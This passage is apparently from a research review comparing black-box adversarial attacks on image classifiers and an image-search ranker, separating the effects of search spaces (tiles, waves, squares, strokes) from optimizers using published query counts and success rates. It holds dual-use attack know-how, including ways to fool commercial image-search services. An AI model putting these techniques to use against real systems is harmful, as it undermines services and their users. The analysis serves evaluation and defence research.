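| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-Attack | 74.2%, 64 | 81.6%, 47 | 63.0%, 88 |
| Bandit, tiles | 56.6%, 112 | 66.4%, 94 | 62.1%, 104 |
| Parsimonious | 72.3%, 113 | 70.8%, 115 | 60.2%, 130 |

The Bayes-Attack paper reports up to 80% fewer queries than Parsimonious. That figure comes from averages that count only successful attacks, such as 17 queries against 79 on ResNet-50. After adjusting for failures, the reduction on ResNet-50 is 43%. With budgets above 1,000 queries, both Parsimonious and the bandit attack do better than Bayes-Attack.

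The 2019 paper may have swapped its results for Inception-v3 and VGG-16. In its results, Inception-v3 is easier to fool than VGG-16 for every attack, but Meunier and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues found it harder. Inception-v3 is also much harder to fool in the results for the later label-only version of Bayes-Attack.

Shukla, Willmott and colleagues tested several decoders on 1,000 MNIST images with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. Nearest-neighbour upsampling and a variational autoencoder did best, ahead of bilinear interpolation, bicubic interpolation and a plain autoencoder. Unlike the variational autoencoder, nearest-neighbour upsampling needs no training images. The two autoencoders aren't directly comparable with the other decoders, because the attack used them to search for a complete adversarial image instead of a perturbation to add.

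Shukla, Willmott and colleagues then ran the attack with 9, 16, 64, 100, 256 and 784 variables, where 784 is the full pixel space. The attack succeeded more often at the intermediate sizes than at 9 or 784. They suggest that the optimizer needs more queries in larger spaces, while the nine-variable space may contain too few successful perturbations.

This result is consistent with Gaussian processes working poorly with many variables, but it doesn't establish that they do. Reducing the number of variables also makes the tiles larger, and Meunier and colleagues found that random tiled noise fools more images at some tile sizes than at others. Random search might therefore also do best at an intermediate size. Running random search at the same six sizes would show how much of the effect is specific to the Gaussian process.

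### A label-only version

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) adapts Bayes-Attack to a target that returns only a label. The loss is −1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong, so every query before the first success gives the same loss.

In this setting, the model doesn't distinguish promising failures from poor ones. If its constant mean is also −1, then μ = L* = −1 everywhere and expected improvement reduces to σ/√(2π). The attack then queries the point where the model's uncertainty σ is largest, which keeps it away from earlier failures. This may still help a little, because the farthest point in a box from a failed pattern is a corner with the opposite signs. If the loss is nearly linear, reversing a pattern that lowered the loss will raise it.

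With a budget of 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the Bayesian-optimization attack succeeded on 67.5% of images on ResNet-50. Sign-OPT, a label-only attack that estimates how the distance to the decision boundary changes with direction, succeeded on 10.3%. But Sign-OPT searched all the pixels, so the two attacks differ in both search space and optimizer.

Under ℓ2, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues also ran Sign-OPT over low-frequency Fourier waves like those in their own attack. The success rates below are for an ℓ2 limit of 20.

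| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, pixels | 43.5% | 22.8% | 60.6% |
| Sign-OPT, low-frequency waves | 56.0% | 34.8% | 70.8% |
| Bayes-Attack, low-frequency waves | 66.7% | 39.9% | 72.0% |

The waves add 10 to 12 percentage points on every network. Switching to Bayes-Attack then adds 10.7 points on ResNet-50, 5.1 on Inception-v3 and 1.2 on VGG-16. When the changes are made in this order, the search space contributes more than the optimizer on all three networks. At an ℓ2 limit of 5, the optimizer contributes more. The waves add at most 1.6 points, and the switch to Bayes-Attack adds 2.6 to 6.1.

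Bayes-Attack's successful attacks take far fewer queries. On ResNet-50 at the larger limit, they average 55, compared with 903 for Sign-OPT over waves. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues attribute this to Bayesian optimization. Another likely reason is that Sign-OPT starts with a large perturbation and uses its queries to shrink it, while Bayes-Attack tries perturbations within the limit from the start. Random search within the limit would have the same advantage.

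Another test uses the same Bayesian optimizer in different search spaces. On ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 limit of 20, the success rate falls from 66.7% with Fourier waves (864 variables) to 33.3% with random patterns (972 variables). The choice of patterns therefore matters, not just the number of variables. The best type also depends on the norm. Tiles succeed more often than waves under ℓ∞ (67.5% vs. 59.2%) but less often under ℓ2 (59.5% vs. 66.7%).

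### The random-search control

The most direct test of a Bayesian optimizer is to compare it with random search in the same space, with the same budget and starting distribution. Ru and colleagues did not run this comparison, and neither of the two Bayes-Attack papers reports it. Ru and colleagues note that Suya and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization with random search in 2017, but for spam e-mails with 57 features.

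There is one such comparison for images, in a much smaller space. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, searched for Perlin-noise textures with only four parameters: two wavelengths, a level of detail and the frequency of the bands. They ran untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. All results below use a budget of 1,000 queries.

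| Attack | Mean queries | Success rate | Failure-adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization, Perlin noise | 8.4 | 92.8% | 80 |
| Random search, Perlin noise | 36.3 | 91.6% | 117 |
| L-BFGS, Perlin noise | 70.1 | 86.5% | 196 |
| Bandit, tiles | 224 | 73.6% | 429 |

Random search comes within 1.2 percentage points of Bayesian optimization and beats both L-BFGS, a method that follows estimated gradients, and the tiled bandit attack, so most of the success rate comes from the search space. In a separate test without any optimizer, 1,000 random Perlin patterns fooled the network on about 92% of the images it had classified correctly, while 10,000 random pixel patterns at the same limit fooled it on about 32%. *Guessing Smart* reports similar evidence under ℓ2. In its random-guessing test, Perlin noise reduced the size of the perturbation by 63% compared with Gaussian noise.

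Bayesian optimization saves queries in this space, but probably fewer than the difference between the reported means. Co and colleagues calculated the random-search queries for each image by dividing the 1,000 patterns by the number that fooled it, rather than by running the attack in sequence. If only one pattern works, this gives 1,000 queries, although trying the patterns in random order would find it after about 500 on average. The correct mean for random search could therefore be as low as about 18, half the reported 36.3, which is still about twice the 8.4 for Bayesian optimization.

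The advantage is less clear when Co and colleagues look for one pattern that works on many images. Within 100 evaluations, Bayesian optimization settled on patterns that did at least as well on new images as 98% of random ones. The best of 100 random patterns would on average rank near the 99th percentile, but it would rank lower on new images if it were chosen using a small training set, as the optimizer's patterns were.

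We can't extend these results directly to Bayes-Attack, because a grid of several hundred variables contains a far wider range of patterns. However, its query counts suggest that random tiles account for much of its success. The attack starts with five random perturbations drawn from a standard normal distribution. If it clips them to ±0.05, these queries are close to the random tiled noise in Qiu and colleagues' attacks. The published algorithm checks for success only from the sixth query on, and the median query count is six for all three networks. At least half of the successes therefore came at the first query that the model chose, based on only five losses.

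On ResNet-50, the attack had therefore fooled the network on at least 37% of the images by its sixth query. Square Attack's random starting noise fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images with its first query. The Gaussian process may contribute more to the later successes, and plotting the success rate of random tiles over the same 200 queries would show how much.

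## Random and greedy search over structured perturbations

Simple searches can serve as controls for elaborate optimizers, including Bayesian ones. If a simple search over tiles needs no more queries than a method that uses a gradient estimate or a covariance matrix, that method's advantage over older pixel attacks comes largely from the tiles. SimBA, Parsimonious and Square Attack all use simple random or greedy searches, and each can search a structured set of changes.

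### SimBA over pixels and cosine waves

SimBA tries orthonormal patterns in random order and keeps each change that makes the true class less likely. It first adds the pattern to the image and queries the classifier. If that doesn't help, it subtracts the pattern instead and queries again, so each round takes one or two queries.

A targeted attack instead keeps changes that make the target class more likely. The same rule applies to single pixel values and DCT waves, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the search space. Guo and colleagues ran the pixel and DCT versions on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50.

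| Goal | Patterns | Median queries | Mean queries | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Pixels | 944 | 1,665 | 98.6% | 3.98 |
| Untargeted | Waves | 582 | 1,283 | 97.8% | 3.06 |
| Targeted | Pixels | 7,038 | 7,899 | 100% | 9.53 |
| Targeted | Waves | 4,854 | 8,824 | 96.5% | 7.04 |

Searching over waves instead of pixels reduces the median number of queries by a factor of 1.6 in untargeted attacks and 1.5 in targeted ones. But it raises the targeted mean by 12%, because attacks on a few images take far more queries or never succeed. On CIFAR-10, where the images are only 32 pixels wide, waves don't help. Both versions always succeed in targeted attacks, with a mean of 322 queries over pixels and 353 over waves.

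Searching over waves takes fewer queries on ImageNet than searching over pixels, partly because fewer queries are wasted. In a test on ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the perturbation lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the waves but only 73% of the pixels. If both signs are equally likely to work, an accepted step takes about 1.5 queries with waves and 2.2 with pixels. This alone would reduce the query count by a factor of 1.45. Waves also lower the probability more per step.

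SimBA looks very strong against more elaborate attacks in the same paper, but its comparison with the tiled bandit attack did not use a common perturbation limit. Even when it searches over single pixels, SimBA needs 1,665 queries, while the bandit attack needs 5,251 and succeeds on only 80.5% of images. However, SimBA could take up to 10,000 steps of 0.2, which allows an ℓ2 norm of 20, while the bandit attack's perturbations had an average norm of 5.

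Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave both attacks an ℓ2 limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Their success rates and query counts give these failure-adjusted means for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, tiles | 2,320 | 1,555 | 1,479 |
| SimBA, waves | 3,970 | 1,778 | 1,206 |
| Square Attack | 1,732 | 682 | 454 |

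Under a common limit on perturbation length, SimBA beats the bandit attack only on VGG-16. On Inception-v3 it fails on 35.5% of the images. Its plain mean of 651 queries doesn't reflect these failures, so it looks better than Square Attack's 1,100. SimBA uses each pattern only once, and Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that it therefore can't undo a step that later turns out to be poor. This does more harm under a tight limit, because each accepted step uses up some of the allowed length.

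A better fixed set of patterns may not help SimBA much. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* compared waves with patterns derived from surrogate gradients and concluded that a well-tuned set of waves is already about as good for SimBA as any single fixed set can be. Square Attack's lower means in the table therefore suggest that changing the optimizer also helps, although Square Attack uses different patterns too.

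### Parsimonious and its splitting blocks

Parsimonious is a greedy vertex search that Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, introduced. On ImageNet it works on a perturbation of 256 × 256 pixels, which it enlarges to the image size by nearest-neighbour upsampling. The attack starts with blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, or 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 variables, all set to −ε. It then proceeds as follows:

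1. Take a batch of 64 blocks. Flip each one to +ε on its own, query the result, and record how much the loss rises.
2. Take the block with the highest recorded gain and measure it again, since earlier flips may have changed its effect.
3. If its gain is positive and still higher than every other recorded gain, keep the flip. Otherwise, store the new value and return to step 2.
4. When no block in the batch has a positive gain, use the same procedure to test whether flipping any +ε blocks back to −ε would help.
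5. After going through all the batches, split each block into four and repeat.

Recording each block's gain saves queries. Suppose three blocks have recorded gains of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. After flipping the first, the attack measures the second again and gets 0.3. Because 0.3 is still above the third block's 0.2, the attack flips the second block without measuring the third again.

The shortcut is safe only if flipping other blocks never raises a block's gain, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues show that classifier losses can violate it. In their two-pixel example, flipping the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is at −ε, but by 1.43 if the first is at +ε. A recorded gain can therefore be too low, and the attack may pass over a useful block. Even so, in a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, greedy flips reached losses comparable to those of a white-box gradient attack.

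Moon and colleagues compared the attack with NES over pixels and the tiled bandit attack on Inception-v3. The budget was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. These are the failure-adjusted means:

| Goal and limit | NES, pixels | Bandit, tiles | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 3,303 | 1,487 | 861 |
| Untargeted, ε = 0.03 | 4,053 | 2,132 | 1,493 |
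| Untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 6,914 | 4,438 | 3,611 |
| Targeted, ε = 0.05 | 16,535 | 32,087 | 7,578 |

Parsimonious does best in every row, although its advantage over the bandit attack shrinks from a factor of 1.7 to 1.2 as ε falls. Searching over tiles doesn't make up for an optimizer that suits the task poorly. In targeted attacks, NES over pixels needs about half as many queries as the bandit attack over tiles, even though Moon and colleagues retuned the bandit attack's learning rates for targeted attacks.

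The query counts suggest that coarse blocks are often enough for untargeted attacks. Testing every block on the coarsest grid once takes 192 queries, not counting repeat measurements, and the median successful untargeted attack at ε = 0.05 took 237. At least half of the successes therefore came on that grid or just after it. Targeted attacks need finer blocks. Their median was 5,373 queries, while testing every block once on the three coarsest grids takes 4,032, so a typical attack probably reached blocks of 8 pixels or smaller.

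The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the blocks from that of the greedy rule or the restriction to vertices, because Parsimonious differs from both rivals in all three. Running the greedy rule over single pixels would isolate the effect of the blocks, but 10,000 queries would be enough to test only about 5% of the 196,608 variables once.

### Square Attack and the shape of its changes

Square Attack uses random search. It differs from the plain random sampling that succeeded on only about 38% of images in Meunier and colleagues' tests, because it builds on the best perturbation so far. Under ℓ∞, it works like this:

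1. Start with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each set at random to +ε or −ε in each colour.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per colour.
3. Query the result and keep the change if the loss improves.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the attack goes on.

The first squares cover 5% of the image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. On an image 224 pixels wide, the squares are 50 pixels wide at first, 18 after 200 iterations and 3 at the end. The attack fixes this schedule in advance, so the size of the squares doesn't depend on the target's outputs.

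Andriushchenko and colleagues tested different shapes of change while keeping the acceptance rule the same. They ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 and 1,000 images. One version changed as many pixels as the squares would cover, but scattered them at random over the image. Another gave each pixel value its own random sign. Every version had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the mean query counts need no correction for failed attacks.

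| Pixels changed | Separate sign for each value | One sign per colour | Gain from shared signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 401 | 339 | 1.2× |
| Square | 153 | 73 | 2.1× |
| Gain from the square | 2.6× | 4.6× | |

Together, the square shape and the shared signs reduce the mean number of queries by a factor of 5.5. The interaction is 1.8, so each helps more when combined with the other. This fits the fact that shared signs make the perturbation smooth only when the pixels are neighbours. But squares help even when each value has its own sign, so smoothness can't explain the whole gain.

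One possible explanation is that networks with convolutional filters respond to changes that fill a whole filter. Of three shapes that each change 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 positions for a 3 × 3 filter, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 × 18 rectangle contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that squares contain the most filter positions for a given area. In their experiment, rectangles took 93 queries on average and squares took 73, so most of the gain over scattered pixels comes from keeping the pixels together rather than from the exact shape. The proof concerns only the first layer and doesn't predict how much the final scores will change.

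The starting stripes matter less. Replacing them with uniform random noise raises the mean from 73 to 91 queries and the median from 11 to 26. The stripes are constant from top to bottom but change at random from one column to the next. On VGG-16, the attack's median is one query, so the stripes alone fool the network on at least half of the images.

These tests don't fully separate the search space from the optimizer. Squares can overlap at any position, so they can form much finer patterns than tiles on a fixed grid. The structure lies mainly in which changes the attack is likely to try, as with the Perlin noise in *Guessing Smart*. Switching from scattered pixels to squares therefore changes the sampling rule as much as the search space, although the rule for using the target's outputs stays the same.

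The failure-adjusted means for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks compare this simple rule with more complex optimizers. Andriushchenko and colleagues took some of the baseline results from earlier papers.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, tiles | 1,264 | 857 | 586 |
| CMA-ES, tiles | 705 | 270 | 229 |
| SignHunter | 566 | 139 | 125 |
| Square Attack | 226 | 73 | 31 |

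Square Attack needs 3 to 7 times fewer queries than CMA-ES over tiles, so an attack doesn't need a gradient estimate or an adaptive distribution to be efficient. The loss explains part of the difference. Square Attack uses the gap between the raw scores of the true class and the strongest wrong class, while this version of CMA-ES uses cross-entropy. Meunier and colleagues' second loss, which also compares two classes, lowered the mean query count of CMA-ES on Inception-v3 to 548, still 2.4 times Square Attack's.

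The version with scattered pixels and separate signs has no spatial structure apart from its starting stripes, yet it averages 401 queries on ResNet-50, less than half the mean of the tiled bandit attack. The stripes don't explain this, because the mean is 393 when the search starts from uniform noise. Either random search is a better optimizer for this task, or the vertices and the loss help enough to outweigh the lack of tiles. The structure of the squares reduces the mean by a further factor of 5.5, but it isn't the only reason Square Attack is efficient.

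Square Attack is also 3.8 times as query-efficient as Parsimonious on Inception-v3, although both search vertices using square regions. Parsimonious tests a batch of blocks before keeping any change, while Square Attack can keep a change after every query. The two also differ in their starting points and losses, and Parsimonious confines its blocks to a grid.

A later variant, Meta Square Attack, learns the proposal distribution instead of using a hand-set schedule. If it keeps the same acceptance rule, any gain over Square Attack comes from its proposals. A fair comparison would have to count any networks or images used to learn the distribution as outside data.

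### STROKE and visible marks

Greedy search also works with changes that are small in area but easy to see. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, paint thin rectangles over an image, each with its own position, angle and colour. STROKE is meant to cover about 1% or 2% of the image but, unlike the other attacks here, doesn't limit how much a pixel can change.

The attack adds one stroke at a time, trying 25 random strokes and keeping the best. Once it has covered enough of the image, it goes back over the existing strokes, removes one, tries 25 replacements and keeps any that improve the loss. At the 2% setting, about 21 non-overlapping strokes of 24 × 2 pixels fill the allowed area of a 224-pixel image, which takes about 525 queries.

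Gupta and colleagues reran two other attacks on the same images and hardware. Patch-RS uses random search to optimize a single patch, and IMPACT uses an evolutionary search over several irregular patches. The test used untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, with 500 images and a budget of 10,000 queries. The mean query counts include each failure as the full budget.

| Attack | Success rate | Failure-adjusted mean | Seconds per image |
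|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE is about 100 times as fast as IMPACT but needs only 5% fewer queries, and 500 images are probably too few to confirm the difference in queries. The elaborate search over irregular patches has no advantage here over greedy search with simple strokes. But the attacks differ in both their shapes and their optimizers, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters.

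STROKE's way of measuring area also makes the comparison less equal than it looks. It stops adding strokes when the average area over all images reaches the threshold, and that average includes images on which it has already succeeded. If 90% of the images finish with 1% of their area covered, the average reaches 2% only when the rest have 11% covered. A separate cap on the number of strokes may stop the attack earlier, but difficult images can still exceed the nominal 2%, whereas Patch-RS and IMPACT stay within their area limits.

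STROKE's larger reported gains on other networks rely on baseline results from the IMPACT paper. On ViT-B/16 at 2%, that paper reports a mean of 1,524 queries for Patch-RS, while Gupta and colleagues measured 2,915 when they ran the attack themselves. A difference of this size could change the apparent gain by almost a factor of two.

Their test of shapes is also hard to interpret. On ResNet-50, with shapes of about the same area, the attack takes an average of 742 queries with circles, 799 with strokes of 18 × 2 pixels and 1,485 with squares of 6 × 6 pixels. A circle and a square of this size are so similar that the twofold gap probably has a cause other than shape, such as the way the area rule affects a batch of images. The success of strokes only two pixels wide suggests that changes don't have to fill a 3 × 3 filter, at least when they can replace the original colour completely.

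Replacing strokes raises the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% setting and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. This comparison overstates the optimizer's contribution, because the version without replacements stops when it has covered the target area, while the full version keeps using queries. Restarting the simpler version until it reached the same query limit would be a fairer control.

### Five attacks on the same networks

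Ughi and colleagues compared GenAttack, Parsimonious, Square Attack, Frank-Wolfe and their own BOBYQA attack on ResNet-50. All the attacks were targeted, with a budget of 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they targeted all nine wrong classes for each of 100 images, which gave 900 attacks for each ε. On ImageNet, they ran 160 to 200 attacks for each ε.

| Network and limit | Queries | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
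|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, ε = 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, ε = 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained, ε = 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

Square Attack does best on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network but far worse than Parsimonious and BOBYQA on the adversarially trained ImageNet network. With at most 200 attacks, the 9-point gap between Parsimonious and BOBYQA is about two standard errors, while Square Attack's gap to both is much too large to be chance. GenAttack had the lowest success rate in every setting except ImageNet at ε = 0.1, where it beat Frank-Wolfe.

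BOBYQA can use intermediate values, but in practice it behaves much like the two vertex searches. *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020), an earlier paper on the same attack, found that a quadratic model of the loss did no better than a linear one and took more queries to set up, so both papers use the linear model.

The attack takes a batch of up to 50 variables and changes each one slightly to measure its slope. It then moves in the direction that a linear model predicts will help most, updating the model after each query. Because the model is linear and each variable is bounded, the best point is a corner, and the attack usually reaches one within five steps. A batch of 50 therefore takes about 55 queries and sets most of the variables to their maximum or minimum.

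BOBYQA differs from Parsimonious mainly in that it measures small changes to all 50 variables before moving them together, while Parsimonious makes full-size flips and remeasures their effects as it goes. Ughi and colleagues attribute BOBYQA's better results at small ε to the linear model being more accurate there. At the smallest ε they tested on ImageNet, BOBYQA's success rate was 1.42 times Square Attack's.

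All three leading attacks also change pixels in blocks. Parsimonious and BOBYQA use progressively finer grids, and Square Attack uses progressively smaller squares. Their lead over GenAttack and Frank-Wolfe could come from these blocks, from their optimizers or from both. Each attack kept its recommended settings and search space, so the comparison did not include GenAttack with blocks or Parsimonious without them.

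GenAttack's low success rates are hard to interpret because its own paper and Ughi and colleagues describe its search space differently. If the published code uses bilinear resizing, GenAttack also searched a smooth space and still finished last in most tests. Its poor results would then be evidence against its genetic algorithm or its settings, rather than against random groups.

In the earlier paper, Parsimonious had the highest success rate on ImageNet at some limits, and Ughi and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how the attacks refine their grids. In their preliminary tests with BOBYQA, neither linear interpolation nor random groups improved on blocks enough to justify the added complexity. They give no query counts for these alternatives, so we can't tell whether blocks were clearly better or all three were about equal.

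On small images, BOBYQA can do well without blocks. The earlier paper ran it over single pixels on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.02, and it succeeded 1.15 times as often as Square Attack on an ordinary network and 1.59 times as often on one trained with distillation as a defence. BOBYQA uses 55 queries for every 50 variables, so 3,000 queries can cover about 2,700 of the 3,072 pixel values in a single pass. On ImageNet, a budget of 15,000 queries would cover only 5% of the pixel values.

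Not retuning the initial square size may explain some of Square Attack's difficulty with adversarially trained networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues normally start with squares that cover 5% of the image, but they used 80% for adversarially trained networks on MNIST and 30% for networks with two other defences. If Ughi and colleagues kept the usual size for their adversarially trained networks, retuning might have improved the result. They don't test this, and larger squares might not help in targeted attacks on ImageNet.

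### The test without blocks

A second experiment by Ughi and colleagues comes closer to removing the spatial structure. Each attack can change only the 1,000 pixels whose brightness varies most relative to their neighbours. Square Attack uses squares one pixel wide, Parsimonious starts on its finest grid, and BOBYQA works on single pixels. The target is an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

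The ranking now depends on ε. Square Attack and Parsimonious do almost equally well when ε is large, Parsimonious does better than Square Attack at ε = 0.05, and BOBYQA does best at smaller values. In the main experiment, Square Attack has the highest success rate on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so its lead there may depend on using squares. On ImageNet, no attack succeeds within 15,000 queries.

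However, the test not only changes the blocks but also prevents the attacks from changing most of the image. If the 1,000 pixels are single colour values, they make up 33% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.4% of an ImageNet image 299 pixels wide. With so few values to change, there may be no perturbation within the limit that produces the target class, in which case a better search couldn't help. The ImageNet failures therefore don't show that attacks on large images need blocks. NES succeeded in more than 99% of targeted attacks on Inception-v3 while searching every pixel separately.

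The choice of pixels could also favour BOBYQA, which does better when it starts with the parts of the image where brightness varies most. Ughi and colleagues had no similar evidence for the other two attacks.

Removing the blocks also affects the optimizers unequally. Parsimonious and BOBYQA go through the pixels in order, so each can test all 1,000 in little more than 1,000 queries. If Square Attack picks single pixels uniformly at random, it will have missed about 37% of them after 1,000 queries and 5% after 3,000. Random selection hardly causes this problem with large squares, which overlap and cover the image many times. Square Attack's shrinking schedule also has no effect once every square is one pixel wide.

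A cleaner test would let each attack change the whole image and run it once with blocks and once with single pixels, using the same images and the same number of trial settings. On CIFAR-10, the 3,000-query budget is large enough to test both fairly. On ImageNet, the single-pixel runs would probably need a much larger budget, or most would fail and give only a lower limit on the gain from blocks.

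## Changing the search space under several optimizers

The closest published work to a crossed comparison of search spaces and optimizers is on image search, not classification. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran five optimizers, each with and without the same reduced search space. Several papers on label-only attacks also come close, testing either one search space with more than one optimizer or several spaces with one optimizer.

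### Five optimizers on a ranking task

An image-search service turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks products by how close their embeddings are to the photograph's. The attack changes the photograph slightly so that the top five products appear in an order the attacker has chosen, and it involves no class label.

The score is an average over the ten possible pairs of the five products. A pair counts +1 if its products appear in the chosen order, and −1 if they don't or if either has dropped out of the visible list. A fully successful attack scores 1. The chosen order is random, so the unmodified photograph scores 0 on average. The attacker sees the ranking but no similarity values, so each query yields one of only 11 possible scores.

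Random search draws every value uniformly between −ε and ε and keeps the best result. Beta-Attack also starts from uniform draws but gradually shifts each variable's distribution towards values that scored well. Particle swarm optimization moves a group of candidates towards the best points found so far. The other two optimizers are NES and SPSA, which is NES with a different distribution of random directions.

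Zhou and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of online products, with a budget of 1,000 queries. The reduced space has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 variables, about 2% of the values in a 224 × 224 image. These scores are for ε = 4/255 with the whole ranking visible. The mean rank is the average position of the five products, counting from 0, and it starts at 2.0.

| Optimizer | Score, pixels | Score, reduced | Gain | Mean rank, pixels | Mean rank, reduced |
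|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.151 | 0.229 | 0.078 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| Beta-Attack | 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.081 | 3.8 | 15.3 |
| Particle swarm | 0.174 | 0.170 | −0.004 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| NES | 0.192 | 0.283 | 0.091 | 4.8 | 15.6 |
| SPSA | 0.171 | 0.284 | 0.113 | 3.9 | 11.9 |

The search space matters more than the optimizer here. Switching from random search to NES raises the score by 0.041 when searching over pixels and by 0.054 in the reduced space. Reducing the space raises it by 0.078 under random search and by 0.091 under NES. The two changes are nearly independent; on a ratio scale, their interaction is 0.97. Random search in the reduced space scores higher than any of the five optimizers over pixels, at all four values of ε from 2/255 to 16/255.

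These are scores after a fixed number of queries, so we can't tell from them how many queries were saved. But they are fairly precise. Each setting covers 10,000 attacks, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.38 in tests on two commercial services, which implies a standard error of about 0.004.

Four of the five optimizers move the products much further down the ranking when they search the reduced space, but the mean rank under particle swarm optimization hardly changes. At ε = 16/255 it is 122.0 over pixels and 121.4 in the reduced space, while random search goes from 117.5 to 650. Zhou and colleagues leave the reason for future work. One possibility is that the particle swarm runs never used the reduced space. If they had, the perturbations would have had a different structure, and such similar ranks would be surprising.

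The gain from the reduced space also depends on ε and on the attack's goal. For the four optimizers that benefit, the gain falls from a factor of 1.6–1.8 at ε = 2/255 to 1.3–1.4 at ε = 16/255. If only the top 50 results are visible, the reduced space lowers the score at ε = 16/255 for random search, Beta-Attack and NES, probably because its perturbations move the photograph's embedding so far that the five products drop out of the top 50. An untargeted attack on a classifier has no such penalty, so it should benefit more from perturbations with a large effect.

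The optimizer matters more in another of the paper's tests, which uses pictures of clothing with only 784 pixels and no reduced search space. NES scores 0.309 after 100 queries, while random search needs 1,000 queries to match it. After 10,000 queries, NES scores 0.438 and random search only 0.320. Because the gap widens with the query budget, the 1,000-query test on product photographs may understate what a better optimizer could achieve with more queries.

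### Estimating a direction from labels alone

HopSkipJump, a widely used label-only attack, starts from a misclassified image and uses a binary search to find a point x′ on the decision boundary between it and the original. It then takes B small random steps from x′, queries each result, and estimates the direction that leads furthest into the misclassified region. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

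n̂ = (1/B) Σ s_b u_b,

where u_b is the random direction of step b, and s_b is +1 if the new image is misclassified and −1 if it isn't. The attack moves along n̂, searches back towards the original image until it reaches the boundary again, and repeats.

Each label reveals only the sign of a slope, but little is lost as long as x′ lies exactly on the boundary and the boundary is nearly flat. With m variables, a captured share of α and B much smaller than m, the expected squared cosine between n̂ and the true gradient is about:

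2αB/(πm).

A score-based estimate from q exact slopes has a squared cosine of αq/m with the true gradient, so the label-only attack needs about 1.6 (π/2) times as many directions for the same accuracy. Its binary searches take additional queries. With 50 directions over the 150,528 pixel values of a 224-pixel image, the label-only estimate has a typical cosine of 0.015. If 9,408 low-frequency waves capture 30% of the gradient, searching over them raises the cosine to 0.032. The squared cosine grows by a factor of αd/m in both kinds of attack, so a space that suits NES should also suit HopSkipJump.

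*QEBA* uses this kind of estimator and changes only the source of the random directions. It tries an interpolated grid, low-frequency DCT components, and the main directions of gradients taken from other networks. This isolates the search space well, because every version uses its queries in the same way. Only the third space needs other networks, so a comparison that includes it also tests the value of outside information.

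Later attacks have reused QEBA's settings with other optimizers. *GSBA$^K$*, for example, uses the same frequency cutoff, although it uses scores rather than labels. A cutoff chosen for one attack may not suit another, because the best cutoff depends on the query budget and on how the optimizer uses its estimates, as well as on the captured share. The different sensitivities of NES and the boundary attack showed this earlier.

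### One low-frequency space under two optimizers

In their 2018 paper, Guo and colleagues ran both the boundary attack and NES in a space of low-frequency waves. They first tested the space without an optimizer, by adding random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet images. The noise fooled ResNet-50 most often when it was limited to about the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, and least often when it was drawn from the full pixel space. In the single-query tests of random tiles, an intermediate size also worked best.

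The table gives the median number of queries over successful attacks on ResNet-50.

| Optimizer | Information and goal | Pixels | Low-frequency waves | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Labels, untargeted | 4,020 | 1,128 | 3.6× |
| NES | Scores, targeted | 22,389 | 12,444 | 1.8× |

The boundary attack appears to benefit twice as much as NES because its low-frequency version also changed the optimizer. The original attack makes two queries per iteration, one after the random step and one after the step towards the original image. Guo and colleagues fixed the size of the random step in the low-frequency version, which let them drop one of the two queries. The median number of iterations falls from 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8, the same as for NES.

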